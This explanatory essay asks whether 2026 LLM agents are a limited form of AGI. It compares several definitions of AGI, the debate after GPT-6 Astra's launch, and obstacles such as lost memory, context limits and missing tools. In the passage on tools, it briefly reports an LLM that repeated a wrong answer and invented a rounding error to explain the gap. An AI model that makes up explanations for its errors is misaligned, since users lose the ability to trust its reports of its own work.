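# Are today's LLM agents a limited form of AGI, and what holds back their usefulness?

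## What an LLM agent is, and what has been meant by AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text to follow it. An LLM agent is an LLM together with software that runs it in a loop, so that it can use tools, receive the results and continue towards a goal. Agents write and repair computer programs, search the web and operate other software, often for hours without help. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with something like the breadth of human intelligence. People who use the term disagree about how much breadth it requires and how to measure it.

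Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether LLMs already qualify as AGI. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, announced an "AGI era" and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Yet agents do less useful work than one would expect from those statements. One explanation is that agents have the intelligence but a limitation hides it. A limitation here is an obstacle that people can remove without adding the ability itself, such as a lack of lasting memory or of access to the right files. The rival explanation is missing intelligence, which means that agents lack an ability that belongs to general intelligence and would still lack it whatever tools or memory people gave them.

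### One agent, one task

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that invoices for Australian customers show the wrong date and asks it to fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Based on that description, Codex would handle the request roughly as follows.

The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt that ends with the programmer's request about the invoices. The prompt also contains general instructions, a list of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search, anything the user has connected), rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the user's standing instructions and the name of the current folder. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that the model processes. The model then generates new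 tokens based on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it behaves.

The reply is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply would probably be a request to search the code for whatever prints invoice dates. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Later replies may request one of the files the search found, then a test that reproduces the wrong date, and then an edit to the line that ignores time zones. If the test still fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt too, so the model can use it in the next attempt. The loop stops when the model replies with an ordinary message, such as a note that the dates are now correct, instead of another tool call. The main product is the changed code on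 the programmer's machine.

The model's weights do not change during this process. Codex also keeps its requests "stateless", in Bolin's word, meaning that the server does not have to store earlier requests because the harness resends the history each time. Whatever the agent has found out about the invoice code by its fortieth step is available at the forty-first only because it is in the prompt.

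Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both the prompt and the output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use it up. Codex deals with this through compaction, in which the harness replaces the long history with a much shorter one when the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, the user had to type a command, and the model then wrote a summary. The current version compacts automatically, and the shortened history includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a plain summary would. Compaction can still lose information, and if the shortened history omits a fix that the agent tried and rejected an hour ago, the agent may well try it again.

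When the session ends, the corrected files stay. But a new session the next morning starts from the same weights and a new prompt, so the agent loses what it discovered (that the dates pass through three modules, that one test fails for unrelated reasons) unless that is in a file that the harness loads or the agent can find. A human programmer would have come back knowing the code a little better. Agents can make up for part of this by keeping notes, and Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, finds it "quite amazing" how far a scratchpad has taken them. Among other things, the two explanations differ on whether notes could ever amount to continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended.

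### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition judges systems by the work they can do, whatever method they use, so an agent that relies on a folder of notes can qualify as readily as one that remembers. The standard is still high, because the system must outperform people rather than equal them, and do so largely unsupervised. OpenAI's more recent statement of its aims, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

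ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs a series of puzzle-like tests for AI, considers that the wrong measure. Its paper *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". This draws on the work of AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts a task, experience is the information it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty is roughly how much the task differs from anything it has encountered. If one program needs a hundred games to learn to play a new board game well and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even if they end up playing equally well. ARC Prize argues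 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill.

The foundation also has a rougher criterion. It would consider AGI achieved when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). A system could learn most new things as fast as a person does and still fail at a few tasks that people find easy. It would then meet the first criterion but not this one.

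In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They draw on human intelligence testing, deriving ten abilities from a standard psychological model: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. They stress that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", since a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

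The agent that fixed the invoices falls furthest short of this definition. One of the ten abilities is storing new long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues regard a huge context window as a way of using working memory to compensate for lacking it. They call this, and the use of search tools to make up for unreliable recall, "capability contortions", and warn that these can create an illusion of generality.

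The fourth definition is a scale from the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates a system separately for performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at most cognitive tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. Above these are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". The comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who can write English. The definition requires a system to be able to learn new skills but not to perform physical tasks.

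Morris and colleagues also want the AGI label to depend on a system's potential, not its deployment. They argue that a system that could replace workers should count even if laws or social objections keep it out of workplaces, and they criticize OpenAI's wording for implying that AGI must be deployed in the economy to qualify. OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition, while Morris and colleagues put it on a separate scale, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits with making autonomy's role clear. Their scheme is weaker on generality, which has only two grades, narrow and general, while performance has several. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts the objection of Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five grades of generality instead.

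| Definition | Standard of comparison | What the system must match or beat | Where lasting memory comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | People at work | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Only as far as the work needs it |
| ARC Prize | A human learner | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Only as far as its absence slows learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | One of the ten |
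| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Learning new skills is among the tasks |

The same system can therefore be AGI under one definition and not under another. An agent might retain nothing without its notes but keep them so well that it outperforms people in most jobs. It would meet OpenAI's definition but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues, at least if the examiner took the notes away. An AI that equaled a well-educated adult in all ten abilities but had no professional training would be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It would not meet OpenAI's, because it would not outperform accountants at accounting or translators at translation, and it would not be "Competent" on DeepMind's scale either until it had learned many trades.

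Real systems show the same split. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC Prize's current test, which is a good sign by Chollet's standard. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most work. Even by Chollet's standard, a strong result on one test does not settle whether a model is AGI, and ARC Prize said of Astra's result that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

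Morris and colleagues use their scale to classify rival definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the LLMs of the time were already AGI. Their standard corresponds to "Emerging" on the scale, while OpenAI's corresponds to "Exceptional", three levels higher. People who disagree about whether AGI is here may therefore agree on everything a given system can do.

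### The statements of 2026

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues wrote more cautiously of "sparks" of AGI in the newest LLMs. Brockman went further in September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He said that people looking back in a few years would place the creation of AGI at about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He was less definite in the interview with Stratechery, recorded before the launch. There he said that AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would meet the threshold most people have in mind.

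Huang followed on 6 September by posting "AGI has arrived" on X. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that the post credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), the first cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which shows demand but is weak evidence of generality.

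Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for LLMs, replied to Huang within hours that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The two executives may still be right, but nobody can check their statements without a standard, and the four standards above would give different answers.

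Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI in circulation. At Davos in January 2026, he said it would need all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art, as well as physical skill (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). He then thought this was five to ten years away. By October his estimate was two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. That would put AGI by his definition around 2028 or 2029. Much of the difference between Hassabis and Brockman is in how they define AGI.

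### Two questions and four positions

Whether a system is general and what limits its usefulness are separate questions. Usefulness here means how much work the system does, to an acceptable standard, that people would otherwise do. A general system may go unused because a company has not yet adopted it (adoption lag), and a narrow one may be very valuable. Each question has two broad answers, which makes four possible positions, and people hold three of them, at least approximately.

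Brockman holds that AI has reached or is reaching generality and that removable obstacles have kept it from being more useful. On this view, whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is an engineering detail. Brockman told Stratechery that the past two years had been a "connector era", in which AI had no access to software that people could use unless somebody wrote a special link. By Brockman's own account, AI gained access to that software when a model became good enough at using a screen, keyboard and mouse. That could be the removal of an obstacle or the arrival of an ability that earlier models lacked.

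Another position is that the systems are general but lack ability. Agüera y Arcas comes closest to this. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view that AGI came with language and that the level of intelligence is a separate dimension. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. A general system can therefore be weak, and its weakness can explain its failures at work without any outside obstacle. Agüera y Arcas does not say what holds back the agents of 2026, so the claim that they lack ability is an inference.

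The third position is that we do not have AGI yet but only removable obstacles stand in the way. It has no prominent advocate, but Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written some months before Astra, describes it as a common response. On this view, the "raw" intelligence is there, and somebody just has to build the right scaffolding (another word for the harness). Todd thinks this is wrong because some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that even if it were right, scaffolding that nobody has built does not give us AGI today. The second objection depends on whether one is judging the model or the agent. A model might be general in the sense that nothing in it needs to change, even if the agent that people can use today is not.

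Hassabis is among those who think the systems are not yet general and still lack something. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he expected that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning, but allowed that scaling up existing methods might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues blame the lack of continual learning for both the low score and lost usefulness. Without it, they write, systems suffer from an "amnesia" that forces them to re-learn the context in every interaction. Marcus, one of their co-authors, shares Hassabis's definition of AGI and the January list of what was lacking, and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade.

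## The case that today's models are already generally intelligent

Brockman and Huang did not say what they meant by AGI. Seven months earlier, four academics at the University of California San Diego, working across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, had made a more careful case in *Nature*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it does. Their claim applies to LLMs with or without the software that turns them into agents, and it concerns only generality. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it.

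Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the LLMs of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

The 2026 argument is roughly as follows. People are generally intelligent, even though nobody is perfect or can do everything. We know this about other people from what they say and do. LLMs now do enough of the same things well enough. So if we hold machines to the same standard as people, LLMs are generally intelligent too. Critics have disputed every step of this argument.

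### What general intelligence requires

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson adds that they look for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within each.

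They then reject four stricter requirements for general intelligence. A system does not have to be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own fields, or master everything, because no person does. It does not have to work like a human mind, since the brain is only one possible design. It also does not have to exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and we do not think less of human intelligence because people lack that ability.

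These points weaken the most demanding definitions of AGI. Hassabis wants a system that could devise something like general relativity, which hardly any individual could do. The points do less to weaken the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is a single well-educated adult. Such a person is neither perfect nor universal but, unlike an LLM, does form lasting memories. Someone could therefore drop all four requirements and still conclude that LLMs fall short.

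A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought that comparing LLMs with individual people was too generous. The commenter argued that we should expect more of LLMs because they have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and compared the argument for their intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that one has achieved flight. This would be a good objection to a claim about efficiency, but it does not show that LLMs fail at the tasks.

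Others doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the Nature title is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects to treating "general intelligence" as equivalent to "AGI", a term many people use for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues admit, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think we can recognize clear cases without one, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. But the disagreement over LLMs shows that they are not a clear case.

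### Judging by behavior

We infer that other people understand something from their conversation, their behavior and how they solve problems, because we cannot observe understanding directly. No single test is conclusive. Chen and colleagues say we should judge artificial systems the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous with an old thought experiment about a table that lists every conversation anyone could have through a keyboard, with a sensible next reply beside each one. A machine that only looked up replies in this table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, because the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table.

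A common response is that nobody could build the table. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because the table only has to be conceivable to show that good output and intelligence are different things.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how we could find out whether something has it. The lookup table is a counterexample to the view that intelligence is nothing more than the right behavior. It is a much weaker objection to the view that behavior is good evidence of intelligence. Since the table could not exist, a real system that handles a wide range of new questions must be doing something other than looking up whole answers. Maudlin responds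 that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin also argues that how a system came about is evidence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery store is real, but should look harder if they know that people have spent a lot of time making imitations and that some may be on the shelf. Likewise, when a person gives a good answer, we know that a human brain produced it, much as our own would. But we know that engineers built LLMs and trained them on human writing, so a good answer from an LLM is weaker evidence.

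This seems right for conversation, because training on human writing would produce humanlike conversation with or without understanding. It is weaker for a correct proof of a new theorem, because imitating how proofs look does not make a proof valid. Maudlin would not accept such a proof as evidence either, having answered no when another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own.

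In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no explanation of human cognitive behavior that leaves out intelligence, but that we can explain LLM behavior without it, as the statistical optimization of token prediction. In Vannacci's view, establishing AGI would require finding behavior that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

Probably no machine could meet that condition, because what a machine does always follows from its mechanism. A complete account of how neurons fire would presumably explain human behavior too, but people would still be intelligent. The term "token prediction" also mainly describes what training rewards. It doesn't specify what the network computes to predict well, and in Johnson's account, Bergen says of these models that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

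Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. But a functionalist can deny that the look-up table is a mind, because the role includes the processes that lead from question to answer.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, focuses on those processes. It describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without them. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about people. The paper also describes a more recent comparison in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions.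 The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even if the input flagged the uncertainty.

This objection is better than the look-up table one because it identifies a difference that shows up in behavior. It also weakens Chen and colleagues' reply to the complaint that LLMs invent facts, which is that people also have false memories and cognitive biases and often assert them with confidence. A commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, and that their mistakes would probably cluster there. If LLMs cannot do this as well, they lack a useful human ability, even though people make things up too. But a person who was always overconfident would still be generally intelligent, so this is a reason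 to trust LLMs less and only a weak reason to deny that they are generally intelligent.

### Three tiers of evidence

Johnson describes the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs already meet the first two tiers, and they do not require the third for general intelligence because so few people meet it.

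The lowest tier has a direct test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the same university found that judges took the LLM GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people. This is weak evidence of any kind of intelligence, however, because the conversations lasted only five minutes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also note that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had reportedly passed a Turing test before by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

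The expert tier is much stronger. Medals and PhD-level answers establish breadth and depth of skill, but most of the critics take generality to include coping with kinds of task that one has not practiced. The results support generality in that sense only as far as the problems differ from those in training. A developer could in principle train a model for mathematics olympiads, then chemistry exams, then legal questions, and end up with a very broad system that still struggled with whatever came next. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

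We can usually infer a person's untested abilities from tested ones. Someone who can solve graduate physics problems can almost certainly also point to the ear on a drawing of a possum. But a commenter at Leiter Reports described how LLMs, asked for a possum with labeled body parts, drew the animal well and placed the labels more or less at random. Another commenter thought this was an engineering problem that developers would probably fix within three years. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, we cannot make the same inference about AI, and a long list of successes is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

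The most important evidence about generality is how LLMs handle novelty. Several commenters at Leiter Reports argued that LLMs only interpolate, or fill in the space between examples they have seen. One said that an LLM could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern but could not come up with "Eleanor Rigby" or an original proof. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples doesn't hold for LLMs, because their inputs vary in so many ways at once that practically every new input falls outside the examples. This commenter also pointed to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new pattern from the prompt and continues it without any change to its weights. Researchers have found circuits inside LLMs that help with this by searching the prompt for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what came next. Because the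 pattern can be newly invented, in-context learning is evidence of generality and not just breadth.

Mathematics has become better evidence since these exchanges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had stayed open because they were obscure. They thought the models were mainly finding existing techniques and recombining them quickly. AI models proved much deeper theorems later in 2026, so neither the point about obscure problems nor the claim that LLMs cannot produce original proofs still applies to AI mathematics as a whole. These results show that models can go well beyond their examples in at least one field. It is still unclear whether they can do so in fields where nobody can check an answer so precisely.

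### Bodies, goals and learning

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that their definition is itself anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent by that definition, so on this reading Chen and colleagues change their definition when embodiment comes up.

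They could avoid the charge by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do. The argument would then be consistent, but it would assume that bodies do not matter instead of showing it. Another commenter, Will Conner, argued that a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which is a reason bodies might matter. An LLM that answers a single question gets no such feedback, but an agent gets some, such as the error message from a failed test, so this version of the objection is stronger against a bare model than against an agent.

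Conner also finds it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals when a situation calls for them. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user starts a task. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say such an oracle would count as intelligent, and that autonomy is separate from intelligence.

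A commenter at Leiter Reports objected that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does that part, the commenter argued, then the user is supplying the generality. Another commenter replied that LLMs appear to set subgoals while reasoning, keep track of them and return to them after a dead end. On this view, LLMs lack larger goals mostly because companies do not want unpredictable products.

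The invoice agent illustrates both points. It could decide for itself how to do the work, for example by writing a test that reproduced the wrong date, but it would not have looked into invoices unless the programmer had asked. Anyone who thinks a person could be highly intelligent while only ever doing assigned work will side with Chen and colleagues here.

A harder problem is that LLMs need vast amounts of data to learn, whereas children learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that this underestimates the gap. Infants learn to speak from far less language than the billions of pieces of data used to train an LLM, so she argues that they are probably recognizing patterns while the LLM relies on sheer quantity.

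The chess example shows only that the two masters have the same skill, so it will not convince anyone who accepts Chollet's definition. Astra's result on ARC Prize's current test supports generality more strongly because it is evidence of what a model can learn after training, although such learning does not last beyond the prompt.

Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, reports that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes rely on policy or political considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so an LLM trained on those opinions isn't exposed to them. One commenter attributed this to ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

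### "Minimum viable AGI"

Programmers who use agents every day have made a more practical version of the case. Worley (2026) posted *AGI is Here* on the forum LessWrong about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Worley recalled that in 2018 he would have required AGI to think, including reasoning in new ways; to plan actions that nobody had envisioned; to achieve goals, including intermediate ones that it set itself; and to be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can".

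Worley finds it hard to deny that both models meet the first three criteria. Flexibility is more debatable, because neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributes this more to their harnesses than to the models themselves. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to count as AGI. It lacks continual learning, full perception and a robot body, which many people had expected AGI to have.

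A system that could only write software might still think, plan and achieve goals. Only the flexibility criterion concerns generality, and it requires a meaningful attempt at most tasks, not success. Meeting the criteria as Worley states them therefore shows breadth only by a fairly low standard. He said in the comments that he was not trying to argue rigorously about what counts as AGI, and that he wrote the post mostly because he was alarmed.

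Some readers thought Worley's experience was unrepresentative. One wrote that the models are best at coding and much less competent elsewhere. Another could not get a model to extract sections from books and reformat them reliably, and suggested that Worley was mistaking an LLM plus a patient expert user for AGI. Worley suspected that the prompts were at fault or that the task was too far from the model's training data, and mentioned giving his own model several hundred lines of instructions. If a model needs that much help with unfamiliar tasks, it is less general than it seems from its best results.

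Another reader proposed a much stricter definition: AGI can do anything a person can do on a computer. A system would count as narrow if it failed at even one computer task that a typical person can do. To make this testable, the reader suggested that AGI should beat half of the human participants on every task. But nearly all people would fail this test too, because they are below average at something. Chen and colleagues are right to reject this sort of requirement.

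### Who moved the goalposts?

Others on LessWrong argue from history that AGI, as people used the term around 2010, arrived around 2021, and that people have kept raising the standard since. They say the word "general" distinguished AGI from programs that did only one thing. A chess program could only play chess, while a general system would be able to play, talk about the game and then change the subject to Descartes, all of which LLMs can do.

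This was probably never the agreed meaning. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wrote in their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* that the term was not fully well defined. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed one of the few standards clear enough to test. He wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted researchers to work towards it by building systems that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform". The LLMs of 2021 were nowhere near meeting Nilsson's standard, and today's agents don't meet it either.

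Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the people who say AGI is already here are the ones who have changed its definition. In their view, the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and Chen and colleagues have weakened it to broad success on tests. Both sides' accusations have some merit. Early writers disagreed enough that each side can find a definition that suits it, so we can't use the term's history to settle whether LLMs are general.

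Moving the goalposts can also be justified. People accepted chess, conversation and exams as signs of intelligence because a person who does well at them can usually do much else. If a machine does well at them but can do little else, they are poor signs of its intelligence.

People who say that AGI has already arrived sometimes point out that the best LLMs now score above 100, the human average, on IQ tests. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program that also beat the average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. It was a student project of about 960 lines, with rules for a few common types of question, such as finding the next number in 7, 10, 13, 16, and a list of 25,143 words for questions about prefixes and suffixes. Its score assumed random guessing on the types of question it could not handle.

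IQ tests are informative about people because the abilities they measure tend to correlate with many they don't. A large vocabulary, for example, suggests that someone is quick to work out what words mean from context, at least when test takers have had similar exposure to words. An LLM has seen practically every word in training, so its vocabulary isn't evidence of that skill. LLMs are far more capable than the 2003 program, but we know that from the range of things they do. An LLM's high IQ score adds evidence that it is good at the kinds of question on the test, but very little evidence that its intelligence is general.

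Nilsson's standard is less open to this problem because it tests learning directly. A tester would pick a job the system does not know, teach the system to do it and see how well it does. But Nilsson does not specify where the system must keep what it learns, so an agent that relied on notes could qualify, as it could under OpenAI's definition.

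## The case that agents are held back by memory, tools and context

If LLMs are already generally intelligent, it is strange that agents still do so little of the work people are paid for. One explanation is that the models reason well enough but lack the memory, tools and context they need. Even an excellent engineer would get little done at a company that told them nothing about the business, locked them out of half its software and erased their memory every evening.

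This explanation is about usefulness, so someone can accept it without calling LLMs AGI. If its strongest form is right, a model will do far more work once people remove the obstacles, even if its weights stay the same. There is some support for this in coding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the harness affected scores more than swapping one leading model for another.

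### Five obstacles

The best-known obstacle is that an agent remembers nothing between sessions. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote essays with an LLM, its suggestions became good after a few paragraphs, once it had seen how he rewrote its drafts, but the next session started from scratch. Developers try to solve this by saving notes or past conversations outside the model and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that Patel could start each session with a collection of earlier corrections. That could well work for a writing style, which a few examples can convey. Months of experience in a job are harder to carry over this way, because someone has to decide what is worth saving and the agent has to find it when it matters.

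The context window limits what an agent can take into account even within a session. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million, but models use long prompts less reliably than short ones. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes agents that control a robot arm and are told near the start to avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens of images and tool results have come after the instruction, and the model may no longer follow it. A stronger model does not remove this risk. The remedy was to store the obstacle's position outside the prompt and have software check each route before the arm moved.

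Patel complained that after compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, though he did not know whether this worked yet.

An agent that lacks tools or permissions can fail however well it reasons. For example, it cannot pay an invoice without access to the company's accounting system, and the remedy is to connect the system and grant permission. But a model may use a tool badly. One user described an LLM that got a math problem wrong and then, when asked, ran a program that gave the right answer. The model still repeated its wrong answer and invented a rounding error to explain the difference. Extra tools can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel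 cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Permission also depends partly on ability, because few companies would let an agent make payments if it made up explanations for its errors.

Most software has menus and buttons made for people, so an agent that works from screenshots has to find the right button every time. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) noted that models found screenshots harder than natural images and that GPT-5 was slower than people at some computer tasks. Developers have tried connecting agents directly to programs, so that they can send commands without using the screen, and training models to use the screen better. Mowshowitz expects training to work because even a long job like filing taxes consists mostly of short, familiar steps that are easy to check. However, only the direct connection clearly removes an obstacle,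 since training may add a skill that the model did not have.

Finally, an agent usually has no information about the place where it works. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or talked to anyone. He thought developers could "onboard" a model by putting all the background in a very long prompt. This only helps with what someone has written down. For example, everyone in an office may know which customer must never get an automatic reminder, though no document mentions it.

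### The genius with amnesia

Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, combines several of these obstacles by imagining a genius who cannot form new memories of events and has very poor executive function, the ability to stay on task and organize one's thinking. Herd thinks this person would be almost useless, and that LLMs are almost useless for the same reason. He compares an LLM to the rear part of the human cortex without the frontal areas, which keep a person on task, or the hippocampus, which helps people remember something after a single experience. He thinks the LLM itself is good enough and developers only have to add the other parts.

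Evidence from real patients supports much of this. An accountant known as EVR had surgery that removed parts of both frontal lobes. According to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, he kept an IQ of over 130 and did well even on tests of executive function, but he could no longer do his job properly, and simple everyday tasks took him hours. Some patients with such injuries can describe a sensible plan but then fail to carry it out. They may do better on tests than at everyday tasks because tests have clear rules, which might also help explain why LLMs do better on exams than at office work.

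Memory loss alone can keep an intelligent person from doing their work. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a doctoral student with damage to both hippocampi after brain inflammation. Three years later his verbal IQ was 116 and his executive function was normal, but memory problems had forced him to give up his degree.

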